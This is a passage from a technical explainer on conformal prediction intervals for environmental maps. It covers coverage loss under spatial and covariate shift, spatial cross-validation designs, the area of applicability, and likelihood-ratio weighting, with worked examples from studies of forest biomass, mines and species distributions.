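
Coverage can also fall when the error at a single place has the same distribution in both regions. Suppose each region has its own offset, which varies between regions with a standard deviation of 15 tonnes, and errors vary around that offset with a standard deviation of 13.2 tonnes. The combined standard deviation is 20 tonnes, as before. All the calibration plots come from one region, so they share one offset, while the new region has another. If the calibration region's offset is zero, its plots show only the local scatter of 13.2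 tonnes, so the threshold is about 22 tonnes and coverage, averaged over possible new regions, is only 72%. If the calibration region's offset is 30 tonnes, the threshold is about 47 tonnes and coverage is 98%. Averaged over all possible calibration regions as well, coverage is about 84%.

The calibration errors in this example are more similar to one another than to the error at the new place. Adding plots from many regions would help, but adding more from the same region would not, because they would all share that region's offset.

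Sen and Saha simulated this kind of failure with 100 measurements in two distant clusters and a new place in one of them. Coverage was close to 90% when all or half of the calibration points were in the new place's cluster, and too low when all were in the other cluster. They also tested a spatial version of conformal prediction, in which the new score's rank should be evenly distributed. When the calibration points were far away, the distribution had two peaks, and too many of the scores were above the threshold.

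All these problems can occur together in real regions. Barber and colleagues used census variables to predict how Democratic votes in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They fitted and calibrated the model on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, then tested it on the other 1,957. The nominal 90% intervals contained the true change in only 74.3% of the test counties. We can't tell from this figure whether the errors were larger, shifted in one direction, or both, but it shows that a calibration set of more than 1,000 points doesn't protect against a change of region.

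### How much coverage can be lost

Barber and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss. Let R be the list of all m + 1 scores, with the new place last, and let Rⁱ be the list after the new place and the i-th calibration point swap positions. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(R, R¹) + … + d(R, Rᵐ)] / (m + 1).

Here d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

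The bound is simpler when all the scores are independent. If D is the distance between the distribution of a single calibration score and that of a score in the new region, each term is at most 2D − D². In the running example, where the standard deviation rises from 20 to 28, D is 0.16. Coverage then falls by at most about 30 percentage points, so it is at least 60%. Actual coverage is 76%, so the bound is correct but loose.

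*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. The two distances are equal for a single score in the running example, but the simpler argument still helps. If the scores are independent, the chance that a new score lies below any given threshold can differ between the regions by at most 16 percentage points, so coverage can't fall below about 74%.

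These distances compare scores, so a difference between regions reduces coverage only if it affects the model's errors. A new region could have much more rainfall without any loss of coverage if rainfall is unrelated to the size of those errors. Two regions with identical rainfall, elevation and satellite images could still have very different errors.

The map-maker can't calculate the bound for a region that has no measurements, because D depends on the distribution of errors there. With enough local measurements to estimate D well, the map-maker could calibrate the intervals on them directly. Barber and colleagues also give a matching upper limit on coverage and note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without such assumptions if the new region bears no resemblance to the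 calibration data.

### No useful guarantee for every single place

A map user might want a stronger guarantee, that the interval at each place has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Marginal coverage does not guarantee this, as the strip of forest shows. Over repeated random draws of ten plots, a hectare 50 kilometres from the western end falls inside its interval 99.9% of the time, because at least one plot nearly always lies further east. A hectare at 95 kilometres falls inside its interval only 40% of the time, even though the average over the strip is 91%.

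Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no method can keep the stronger promise usefully without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, state the result this way. Suppose a method guarantees

P(the interval contains the true value, given predictors x) ≥ 1 − α

for every possible distribution of the data and almost every x. Then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For continuous predictors such as elevation or rainfall, that means essentially everywhere.

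A new place almost never has exactly the same predictor values as a calibration plot. Without the assumption that similar predictor values go with similar outcomes, the measurements can't rule out any outcome at the new place.

A weaker guarantee is 90% coverage within every group of places that makes up at least a tenth of the map, however someone defines the group. The map-maker can achieve this by using 99% intervals. If only 1% of all true values fall outside their intervals, then at most 10% can do so within any such group, even if all the misses are there. These intervals require at least 99 calibration points, and in the running example they widen the range from ±33 to ±52 tonnes. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this kind of solution.

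Separate thresholds for groups such as land-use types still work, and Lei and Wasserman call the resulting guarantee local validity. Assumptions about the surface can also help. Mao and colleagues found that their method has the right coverage at every location if the locations are spread uniformly over a sphere and the correlation between two places depends only on the distance between them. They acknowledge these conditions are strong.

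All these results apply to places that come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Even the weaker guarantee for large groups doesn't cover a region without any calibration plots.

### Why predictors can't reveal a changed relation

Predictors from the new region can reveal covariate shift but not relation shift, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds shows.

Two hypothetical worlds have identical calibration regions, where forest 30 metres tall holds 150 tonnes per hectare on average. The new region also has forest 30 metres tall, and its satellite, elevation and rainfall values are the same in both worlds. That forest also averages 150 tonnes per hectare in the first world, but it averages 225 in the second, where its wood is denser. The scatter around each average is 20 tonnes per hectare.

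Any method that uses only the calibration data and the new region's predictors has the same inputs in both worlds, so it produces the same intervals. An interval of 117 to 183 tonnes has 90% coverage in the first world and about 2% in the second. For the same reason, a warning system that raised an alarm in 90% of surveys in the second world would also do so in 90% of surveys in the first, where nothing is wrong.

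The map-maker could choose an interval wide enough for both worlds. The shortest one with 90% coverage in each runs from about 124 to 251 tonnes, nearly twice the original width. But another world might have forest with 300 tonnes, and without a limit on how much the relation can change, no finite interval is wide enough for every possible world. In practice, ecologists can exclude the most extreme worlds because they know roughly how dense wood can be and how closely trees can grow. The interval then depends on that knowledge as well as the calibration data.

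In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) treat this kind of shift as a separate source of uncertainty whose size typically can't be observed. They add that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for new data from the same distribution, so whether the estimate rises after a shift depends on the method. Sialelli and colleagues conclude that modelling alone can't verify uncertainty estimates in regions without reference data, and they suggest labelling the estimates as unverified where no credible substitute test exists.

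### Species maps and new environments

Ecologists often train a model where people have observed a species and then apply it to another continent or a future climate. Poisot calls conformal prediction (CP) particularly promising for such transfers because they involve covariate shift, "a prediction context that CP is robust to".

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average across the calibration region, but not within each type of forest. Suppose a biomass model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 tonnes in short forest and 30 in tall forest, and the relation between height and biomass is the same everywhere. If 80% of the calibration region is short forest, the 90% intervals are ±30 tonnes. They contain the true value in 95% of short forest and 68% of tall forest. In a new region where 80% of the forest is tall, coverage falls to about 74%, although only the mix of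 heights has changed.

One of the two works that Poisot cites for the claim is a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues, who proved a guarantee for a modified method. Wieczorek restates its conditions:

- The outcome must have the same distribution, given the predictors, in both regions.
- Every kind of place in the new region must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data.
- The map-maker must know how much more common each combination of predictor values is in the new region, and must weight the calibration scores accordingly.

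Poisot's demonstration doesn't use these weights. It maps reported sightings of Sasquatch in the western United States, which are probably mostly of misidentified black bears but have many features of real species records. The method assigns each location a set of credible outcomes: present, absent, both or neither. It uses current data to set separate thresholds for presence and absence, which Poisot then applies to climate projections for 2081–2100.

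Poisot also measured the novelty of each location's climate, defined as its distance from the closest match in the training data. Novelty was higher in the future climate, but it wasn't higher in the places where the prediction became uncertain. The most novel climates were in areas where the model expected the species to keep its range. Poisot takes this as a sign that species may respond to novelty in a complex way. The same pattern might also appear if the thresholds failed to reflect the lack of comparable training data.

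Poisot concedes that very high novelty is likely to make the data locally non-exchangeable, but suggests that the method may be more robust to covariate shift than expected. The projections can't be used to test this, because there are no observations from 2081–2100. Even with the correct weights, the guarantee would hold only if the species' relation to climate stayed the same, and that relation could change if the species adapts or a competitor moves in.

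## Testing coverage for places without measurements

Map-makers can check an interval only where someone has measured the true value. To learn how intervals perform elsewhere, they hide some measurements from the model, make intervals for those places, and count how many contain the hidden values. The result depends on which measurements they hide. In the running example, the same intervals have 90% coverage at test plots in the calibration region and 76% at test plots in the new region.

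### New plots in the region of use

The most direct test of coverage is to measure new plots at random places in the region of use and count how many of the measurements fall inside the map's intervals. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that only a probability sample of this kind gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy, and that every other test is a proxy. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, point out that the estimate remains unbiased even when test plots lie beside training plots.

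A modest number of plots can reveal a large shortfall in coverage. Suppose crews measure 30 random plots, and the map-maker rejects the nominal 90% intervals if seven or more measurements fall outside them. If coverage really is 90%, the map-maker will wrongly reject the intervals about 3% of the time. If coverage is only 76%, the map-maker will correctly reject them 60% of the time. With 100 plots and rejection at 17 or more misses, the false alarm rate drops to 2% and the detection rate rises to about 96%.

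Many regions don't have even 30 random plots, so map-makers usually reuse the measurements they have. In *cross-validation*, they divide the plots into groups called folds, train the model on all but one fold, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until they have tested the model on every fold. Cross-validation designs differ in what else they remove from training along with each test plot.

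| Design | What it removes from training | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | A random share of the plots, often a tenth | Performance at new places that resemble the existing sample |
| Spatial blocks | All plots in one compact area | Performance in an unsampled area of about that size |
| Buffers | All plots within a chosen distance of the test plot | How performance changes with distance from the nearest plot |
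| Held-out regions | Every plot in one country, state or other region | Performance in a new region, if it differs from the measured ones about as much as they differ from each other |
| Weighted random folds | The same plots as random folds, but test plots in sparsely sampled areas count for more | Average performance over the whole map, if every part of it has some plots |
| Distance-matched folds | Groups of plots chosen so that test plots are as far from training plots as the map's pixels are | Average performance over this particular map |

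A test of conformal intervals has to keep the test region's plots out of the calibration set as well as the training set. Otherwise, the threshold would reflect errors in that region, which can't be known for a region without measurements.

Testing is more complicated with air monitors because each one supplies many readings. *Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (2026), which maps fine particles across Africa, keeps all the readings from a monitoring location in one fold, so the model never trains on readings from a test station. However, each fold includes stations from North, West, Central, East and Southern Africa, so the test measures how the intervals perform at a new station in a part of Africa that already has monitors, not in a part that has none. Intervals usually perform worse when whole regions are held out. When Sen and Saha held out entire US states, all four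 approaches they compared fell short of nominal coverage.

### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon had good validation statistics but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the validation was flawed. They couldn't retest the maps because their location data were not public, so they built a similar model from inventories of logging concessions in five countries.

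The inventories covered more than 190,000 plots and 11.8 million trees. Ploton and colleagues averaged the plots into pixels one kilometre across and kept 28,225 pixels for the model. A random forest predicted biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables for climate, terrain and soil.

With ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the root-mean-square error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of average biomass. The researchers then grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each up to 150 kilometres across, and left out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass of the training pixels everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

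They also tested single pixels after removing all training data within a buffer around each one. R² was about 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 kilometres, and close to zero beyond 100 kilometres. Removing nearby data can also remove the only examples of a particular climate or terrain, so they included a safeguard against forcing the model to extrapolate.

The model seems to have learned where pixels were rather than how biomass depends on the predictors. A second random forest that used only geographic coordinates performed about as well at every buffer distance. The climate, terrain and satellite variables also identified a pixel's location to within about 25 kilometres. A model with that information can predict biomass from nearby training pixels, but it has no basis for a prediction when there are none. The usual check for spatial patterns in the errors didn't reveal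 the problem, because the errors from random folds had none.

Ploton and colleagues measured accuracy, not coverage, but their figures allow an estimate of coverage. If the errors followed a bell curve, 90% intervals calibrated on the random folds would be ±93 tonnes per hectare. With the larger errors from the spatial clusters, those intervals would contain the true value only about 77% of the time.

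Ploton and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of using the satellite data might predict biomass better. But their criticism of random folds applies beyond biomass. Random folds had given an R² of 0.86 for a published world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms). Ploton and colleagues obtained 0.80 from the same data using only coordinates.

### The case against spatial blocks

Many ecologists concluded that test plots should always be far from training plots, but others objected. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, Wadoux and colleagues rejected spatial cross-validation altogether in a 2021 paper and recommended probability samples instead, with random folds as a possible fallback.

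The objection to removing every plot near the test locations is that it makes the map look worse than it is. A real map includes many pixels close to training plots, and those plots improve the predictions there. Each model in the test is also trained without a whole area of data, so it tends to be worse than the final model, which uses all the data.

To measure this bias, de Bruin and colleagues needed the true value at every pixel, so they treated existing maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth. They drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points from these maps with each of five sampling designs, which ranged from an even grid to tight clusters with large gaps. They fitted a random forest to each sample, calculated its actual error over the whole map, and compared this with the error estimated by each kind of cross-validation.

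When the sample points were evenly spread or random, spatial blocks overstated the error in all 100 samples, while random folds were within 10% of the true error in nearly all of them. Blocks also overstated the error for clustered samples without large gaps. Random folds understated the error in clustered samples because most of their test points lay in areas where the model had plenty of training data.

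The design with large gaps reproduced the layout of Ploton and colleagues' pixels in Europe. With this design, nearly every method except spatial blocks made the maps look much too accurate. Blocks came closest to the truth but still slightly overstated accuracy for biomass. Both sides of the dispute were therefore right about particular samples. Blocks suited the sparse layout in central Africa, but they would have been misleading for a well-spread national inventory.

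One limitation of the study is that maps are smoother than real forests and soils, so models fitted to map values tend to be more accurate than models fitted to field measurements. De Bruin and colleagues acknowledge this but see no reason why it would change the direction of the biases.

### Giving sparse areas more weight

For moderately clustered samples, de Bruin and colleagues recommend keeping random folds and changing how much each test point counts. They estimate the sampling intensity around each point, meaning how densely the surrounding area has been sampled, and use its inverse as a weight wᵢ. They applied this to squared errors, but the same formula works for coverage:

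coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the interval at test point i contains the measurement and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a map-maker has 100 test plots. Ninety are in a well-studied tenth of the map, and the measured values at 84 of them fall inside their prediction intervals. The other ten are scattered over the remaining nine-tenths, and the values at seven of them fall inside. The unweighted coverage is 91%, but weighting each region by its share of the map's area gives 0.1 × 93% + 0.9 × 70%, or 72%.

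The weighted figure is closer to the coverage a user of the whole map would get, but it depends almost entirely on ten plots. If one more of them had a measured value inside its prediction interval, the figure would rise by nine percentage points. Weighting also can't help where there are no plots. In de Bruin and colleagues' tests, weighting worked well for moderate clustering, left substantial bias when clustering was strong, and failed for the samples with large gaps.

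### Matching the test to the map

A map-maker can choose folds that match the map's distances to training data instead of changing the weights. The map-maker first calculates the distance from each pixel to the nearest training plot. If half of the pixels are more than 30 kilometres from the nearest plot, about half of the test plots should also be more than 30 kilometres from the nearest plot left in training.

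*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for this called k-fold nearest neighbour distance matching (kNNDM). It groups the plots in many ways and compares two cumulative curves for each grouping. One curve shows the distances from the map's pixels to the nearest training plot, and the other shows the distances from hidden plots to the nearest plot still in training. The algorithm selects the grouping with the smallest area between the curves. The resulting folds are far apart, much like spatial blocks, when the plots are clustered, and close to random when the plots are evenly spread.

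Estimated coverage depends on how far the test plots are from the training plots. Suppose intervals have 90% coverage within 10 kilometres of a training plot, 82% between 10 and 50 kilometres, and 75% farther away. If 20%, 30% and 50% of the map's pixels lie in these three zones, coverage for the whole map is about 80%. Random folds would give an estimate of about 90% if nearly every plot had a neighbour within 10 kilometres, while very large blocks would give about 75%.

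Linnenbrink and colleagues call such methods *prediction-domain adaptive evaluation* and argue that these methods could settle the dispute over random and spatial folds. They repeated and extended Wadoux and colleagues' simulation, which uses 28 predictors and treats a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They placed the training plots in four ways: at random, with some areas missing, in clusters, and entirely outside the area to be mapped. They ran each simulation 100 times.

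Random folds understated the error when plots were clustered. In the three cases where at least some plots lay inside the mapped area, spatial blocks overstated the error and distance-matched folds estimated it reliably. When all the plots lay outside the mapped area, all the cross-validation methods understated the error.

Matching distances was not enough there because the new area had predictor values that were absent from the training data, and holding out plots from the training area can't test the model on those values. Linnenbrink and colleagues add that the relationships between predictors and biomass may also differ in a new region. Two of the three authors helped develop kNNDM, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful. Their results for new areas do agree, though, with de Bruin and colleagues, who concluded that no method they tested is guaranteed to assess errors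 in areas without samples.

### Coverage at three Australian mines

Most of this research measures prediction errors, but Sakib, Datta and colleagues (2026) report coverage in *GeoDose-CP*. They predicted the yearly change in green plant cover at three coal mines in New South Wales, using cells 90 metres across. The "true" values came from a satellite product, so the test shows how often the intervals contained the change that product recorded, which may differ from the change on the ground.

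The study used a random forest with ordinary split conformal prediction and a nominal coverage of 90%. The table compares a random split of the cells with one that leaves buffers between the training, calibration and test areas. Widths and errors are in percentage points of ground cover.

| Split | Coverage | Mean interval width | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.6% | 12.8 | 5.4 |
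| Buffered | 83.8% | 31.0 | 10.2 |

The random split gave almost exactly the coverage expected from the rank argument. With buffers, coverage fell by about six percentage points even though the intervals were more than twice as wide. The buffered width is an average over 60 test cells. The intervals probably widened because the calibration cells were no longer next to training cells, so the model made larger errors on them and the threshold rose. The wider intervals still covered too few of the test values, which suggests that errors in the test areas differed from those in the calibration areas.

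Coverage also differed widely between the mines. It was 83.8% overall, but 96% at Mt Arthur, 80% at Hunter Valley Operations and 62% at Bulga. The low coverage at Bulga depended partly on the model. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the random forest with XGBoost, which also combines decision trees, coverage rose to 99% at Bulga but stayed at 80% at Hunter Valley Operations. Testing one model at one mine is therefore not a reliable guide to coverage at other mines or with other models.

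All three mines contributed training data, so even the buffered split doesn't test performance at a new mine. Sakib and colleagues tried to test this with the full GeoDose-CP method, in a separate benchmark with real mine locations and simulated outcomes. The method returns no interval when it lacks suitable calibration data nearby, and it returned none for any of the 375 requests at held-out mines.

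### Nordic forests with artificial gaps

Testing on held-out regions can also reveal errors that an overall accuracy figure does not show. Balazs, Miettinen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale forest resource mapping with spatial gaps in the training data*, used 27,741 inventory plots from Norway, Sweden and Finland. They divided the three countries into 10-by-10-kilometre cells. For each cell, they removed all plots within a circle around its centre, trained a model on the nearest plots outside the circle, and tested it on the plots inside the cell. The circle's radius ranged from 7 to 141 kilometres.

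Larger gaps had little effect on the root-mean-square error for total biomass. With a random forest trained on 3,000 plots, the error stayed at 53–55% of average biomass in Finland and Sweden and at 70–72% in Norway. This seems to contradict the results from central Africa, but the experiments differ in two ways. The smallest Nordic gap was 7 kilometres, so no test had training plots right beside the test plots. The Nordic models also used only seven satellite bands, which probably contain much less information about a plot's location than climate and terrain do.

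Local bias grew with the gap. Balazs and colleagues calculated the average error over neighbourhoods of 300 plots, using random forests trained on 500 plots. The local bias was never more than 12% of average biomass in either direction with a gap of 7 kilometres, but it reached 28% with a gap of 78 kilometres. Predictions tended to be too high where a low-biomass area was surrounded by denser forest, and too low where a high-biomass area was surrounded by sparser forest.

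Such a bias barely increases the root-mean-square error because the scatter between individual plots is so large. If the scatter is 54% of average biomass, adding a bias of 28% raises the error only to 61%. Coverage also changes little. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% intervals based on the scatter alone would still contain the true value about 85% of the time. But a bias of 28% is a serious error for someone who sells carbon from the whole neighbourhood. A developer validating a biomass map for the Verified Carbon Standard should therefore check the average error in each held-out region as well as coverage.

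The study also contains a likely case of relation shift. When the gap was large, models for Norway relied partly on Swedish plots, which tend to hold more biomass than Norwegian plots with the same satellite values. The bias for Norway as a whole grew from 1.7% to 3.7%.

### The area of applicability

Cross-validation gives an average error for the whole map or for each held-out region. It doesn't identify the pixels where that average is irrelevant because the training data include no similar conditions. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) presents a method for finding these pixels and defines the *area of applicability* as the part of a map where, on average, the model's cross-validation error applies.

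The method starts by measuring how far each pixel is from the training data in terms of its predictors:

1. Subtract each predictor's training average and divide by its standard deviation, so that metres and millimetres become comparable.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, so that differences in irrelevant predictors hardly count.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance dₖ from pixel k to the nearest training plot in this weighted predictor space.
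4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training plots.

The result is the *dissimilarity index*:

DIₖ = dₖ / d̄.

An index of 0 means a training plot has identical predictor values. An index above 1 means the nearest training plot is farther away than training plots typically are from each other.

Suppose a biomass model uses canopy height, with a standard deviation of 5 metres and an importance of 2, and rainfall, with a standard deviation of 300 millimetres and an importance of 1. A pixel has a 34-metre canopy and 1,800 millimetres of rain, and the nearest training plot has a 28-metre canopy and 1,500 millimetres of rain. The weighted difference is 2 × 6/5 = 2.4 for height and 300/300 = 1 for rainfall, so the distance is √(2.4² + 1²) = 2.6. If d̄ is 2.8, the index is 0.93. A second pixel with the same nearest plot, but a 29-metre canopy and 1,560 millimetres of rain,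 has an index of 0.16.

To set a threshold, the map-maker calculates the index for each training plot, using the nearest training plot in a different fold. These values measure how unfamiliar the test plots were during cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 rule sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. Their 2021 rule, which *waywiser* (2023) describes, adds 1.5 times the interquartile range to the 75th percentile. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.10 and 0.26, the interquartile range is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50. The pixel with an index of 0.93 is then outside the area of applicability, and the one with 0.16 is inside. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) uses the 2021 rule to map where a model of old-growth forest applies in the Carpathian Mountains.

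Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after 972 simulations in which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. In one example with 50 random training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

The area of applicability depends on the folds, which helps explain the dispute over them. In another simulation, the training points lay in tight clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021, and the actual error was 0.024 within the small area of applicability for those folds. Hiding whole clusters gave an estimate of 0.039, and the actual error was 0.043 within a much larger area. Both estimates were about right for their own areas, but applying the smaller one to the larger area would understate the error there.

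### What the index can't detect

The dissimilarity index uses only predictors, so it can't detect relation shift. Every pixel has the same index in both imaginary worlds described earlier, so the index can be 0 even where denser wood makes the prediction 75 tonnes too low. A Norwegian plot with the same satellite values as a Swedish training plot would also have an index of 0.

Meyer and Pebesma couldn't have found this weakness in their simulations, because they calculated the outcome from climate variables with the same formula throughout Europe. They note that the index will also track the actual error less closely when the predictors explain the outcome poorly, as they often do for biomass and soil carbon.

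A predictor that accounts for the difference, such as wood density, would help if a map of it existed. Adding geographic coordinates would make distant places look dissimilar whether or not the relation had changed.

A high index doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, either. The model may extrapolate well, but nobody can tell without measurements. The index also uses only the distance to the nearest training plot, so a pixel close to one isolated plot gets the same value as a pixel surrounded by plots at that distance.

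### Using the area of applicability with intervals

A map should include both intervals and the area of applicability because they provide different information. The Estonian soil study showed that intervals aren't reliably wider on unfamiliar land. Being inside the area of applicability doesn't guarantee coverage, because its definition concerns only the average error.

The map-maker should use the same folds to calibrate the intervals, test their coverage and set the dissimilarity threshold. If the calibration errors come from random folds but the threshold comes from held-out regions, the map will show narrow intervals in places where only the larger errors from held-out regions apply.

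It also helps to report coverage separately for test plots with low, medium and high dissimilarity. If coverage falls as dissimilarity rises, the map-maker can widen the intervals for less familiar pixels. Meyer and colleagues' CAST software has a function that estimates uncertainty from distances and the density of data in predictor space. This approach needs test plots with high dissimilarity, which are most likely to come from held-out regions.

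Outside the area of applicability, the map-maker can leave the interval out or label it as unverified. Sialelli and colleagues note that even a rough measure of uncertainty may be enough to mask unreliable regions. Leaving out the interval makes the map less complete, but a 90% interval there would wrongly imply that its coverage had been tested.

Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the index to decide where to collect more data. New training plots are most useful in large areas with high dissimilarity. Plots for testing coverage should still be a random sample of the whole region of use, including the parts that look familiar, because relation shift would otherwise go unnoticed there.

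## Reweighting the calibration data toward the new region

The simplest way to restore coverage in a new region is to calibrate the intervals there. The map-maker keeps the model trained elsewhere, measures some plots at random places in the new region, and uses only the model's errors at those plots as scores. The rank argument works for any fixed model, so the training data can come from anywhere. The guarantee holds even if the relation between predictors and biomass is different in the new region, because the local errors include the effect of that difference.

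The difficulty is getting enough plots. In the running example, errors in the new region have a standard deviation of 28 tonnes per hectare, so the correct 90% interval is ±46 tonnes. With nine local plots, the minimum for a finite interval, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors. If crews repeated the survey many times, 80% of the thresholds would lie between about 34 and 71 tonnes. Even with 20 plots, coverage has an 18% chance of falling below 85%. The map-maker may also want to keep some local plots for training.

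The old region may have hundreds of measurements, some of them from land that resembles the new region. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to give the measurements from similar land more influence on the threshold.

### Weights from the predictors

In the earlier example, the model's errors are twice as large in tall forest as in short forest. Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals falls to about 74% when the share of tall forest rises from 20% in the calibration region to 80% in the new one. The calibration set includes tall forest, but in too small a proportion to match the new region.

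The *likelihood ratio* w(x) measures how much more common the predictor values x are in the new region than in the calibration region. For tall forest it is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and for short forest it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each of the m calibration points, and the new place itself, then gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(xₘ₊₁)].

The map-maker sorts the calibration scores from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold q, and the interval is f(x) ± q as before. The score at the new place is unknown, so the calculation treats it as infinite. If every ratio is 1, each weight is 1/(m + 1), and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

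With a large calibration set, weighting raises the threshold in this example from 30 to about 46 tonnes, which brings average coverage in the new region back to 90%. Coverage is still uneven, at about 87% in tall forest and nearly 100% in short forest.

To see why the weights work, imagine a list of all m + 1 places with their true values, but without a note of which place is the new one. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, treat many conformal methods this way: they reveal part of the information about the data and work out the probabilities of the rest. If the places are independent draws and the i-th one is new, the joint density of the list is

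w(xᵢ) × [p(x₁)p(y₁|x₁) × … × p(xₘ₊₁)p(yₘ₊₁|xₘ₊₁)],

where p(x) is the density of the predictors in the calibration region and p(y|x) is the density of the outcome given the predictors. The product in brackets is the same whichever place is new, so it cancels, and the probability that the i-th place is new is pᵢ. The new score therefore lies at or below the weighted 90% point of all m + 1 scores at least 90% of the time. Treating the unknown score as infinite can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds.

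### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In practice, the map-maker has to estimate the likelihood ratio. One way is to label the calibration plots 0 and a sample of pixels from the new region 1, then train a classifier to estimate p̂(x), the probability that a place with predictors x has the label 1. The estimated ratio is

ŵ(x) = p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x)).

With equal numbers of places from the two regions, an accurate classifier would give tall forest a probability of 0.8 and short forest 0.2, which correspond to ratios of 4 and 0.25. Unequal numbers would multiply every ratio by the same constant, which cancels when the map-maker calculates the weights. The classifier uses only predictors, which the map-maker has for every pixel, so it needs no biomass measurements from the new region.

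Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing cross-sections), using five predictors. They created a shifted test set by drawing some kinds of measurement more often than others, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weights from the true ratio raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0% with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier.

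This was a favourable test, because resampling changes only the mix of predictor values already in the data. A real change of region could also introduce new values and change how the predictors relate to the outcome.

### How many measurements remain useful

Weighting makes the threshold depend on fewer measurements. A common approximation for the *effective sample size* is

m_eff = (w₁ + … + wₘ)² / (w₁² + … + wₘ²),

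where wᵢ is short for w(xᵢ). With equal weights it equals m. If a calibration set has 160 plots in short forest and 40 in tall forest, with ratios of 0.25 and 4, the effective sample size is about 62 instead of 200. In the airfoil experiment, weighted coverage varied more from split to split than unweighted coverage did. Tibshirani and colleagues found almost the same variation when they ran the ordinary method, without a shift, on a calibration set cut down to the effective sample size.

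The loss can be much greater. Suppose only ten of 200 calibration plots resemble the new region, with a ratio of 20 each, and the other 190 each have a ratio of 0.1. This would happen if one kind of forest covered about 5% of the calibration region and 91% of the new one. The ratios add up to 219, and the effective sample size is about 12.

A new place in that kind of forest also has a ratio of 20, so its weight is 20/239, or 8.4%. The calibration scores have the other 91.6% of the weight, which is just enough for a finite 90% interval. The threshold can't be lower than the largest score among the ten similar plots, because leaving out one of those plots would reduce the total weight to about 83%.

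With eight similar plots and 192 others, the ratios add up to 179.2. The new place's weight is then 20/199.2, or 10.04%, which leaves 89.96% for the calibration scores. This is less than the required 90%, so the interval is infinite.

An infinite interval is correct here. With eight relevant errors, the new error has about a one in nine chance of being larger than all of them, and the data don't limit how much larger it could be. A finite 90% interval would require an assumption about the shape of the error distribution, which distribution-free methods avoid. The map-maker could offer an 80% interval instead, or measure one additional similar plot. Sakib and colleagues' method similarly returned no intervals at held-out mines, where it lacked suitable calibration data.

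Even when a weighted interval is finite, its coverage guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the calibration set the map-maker has. The map-maker gets this guarantee by running the weighted method at a higher nominal coverage level, which widens the intervals.

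How much higher depends on how the proof treats large ratios. In one example, the ratio is about 21 for a small set of predictor values and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest ratio treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. But the ratios must average 1 over the calibration region, so the large ratio can occur in only about 0.05% of it, and the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth. Capping the ratio can therefore give narrower valid intervals, as long as the map-maker accounts for the error the cap introduces.

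### Weighting by similarity to each place

Localised methods choose a separate set of weights for every place on the map. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, gives more weight to calibration points whose predictors resemble those of the new place. A typical choice is

H(x, xᵢ) = exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where d measures how different the predictors are and h, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls as they diverge. The new place has a weight of 1 before normalisation, and its score again counts as infinite.

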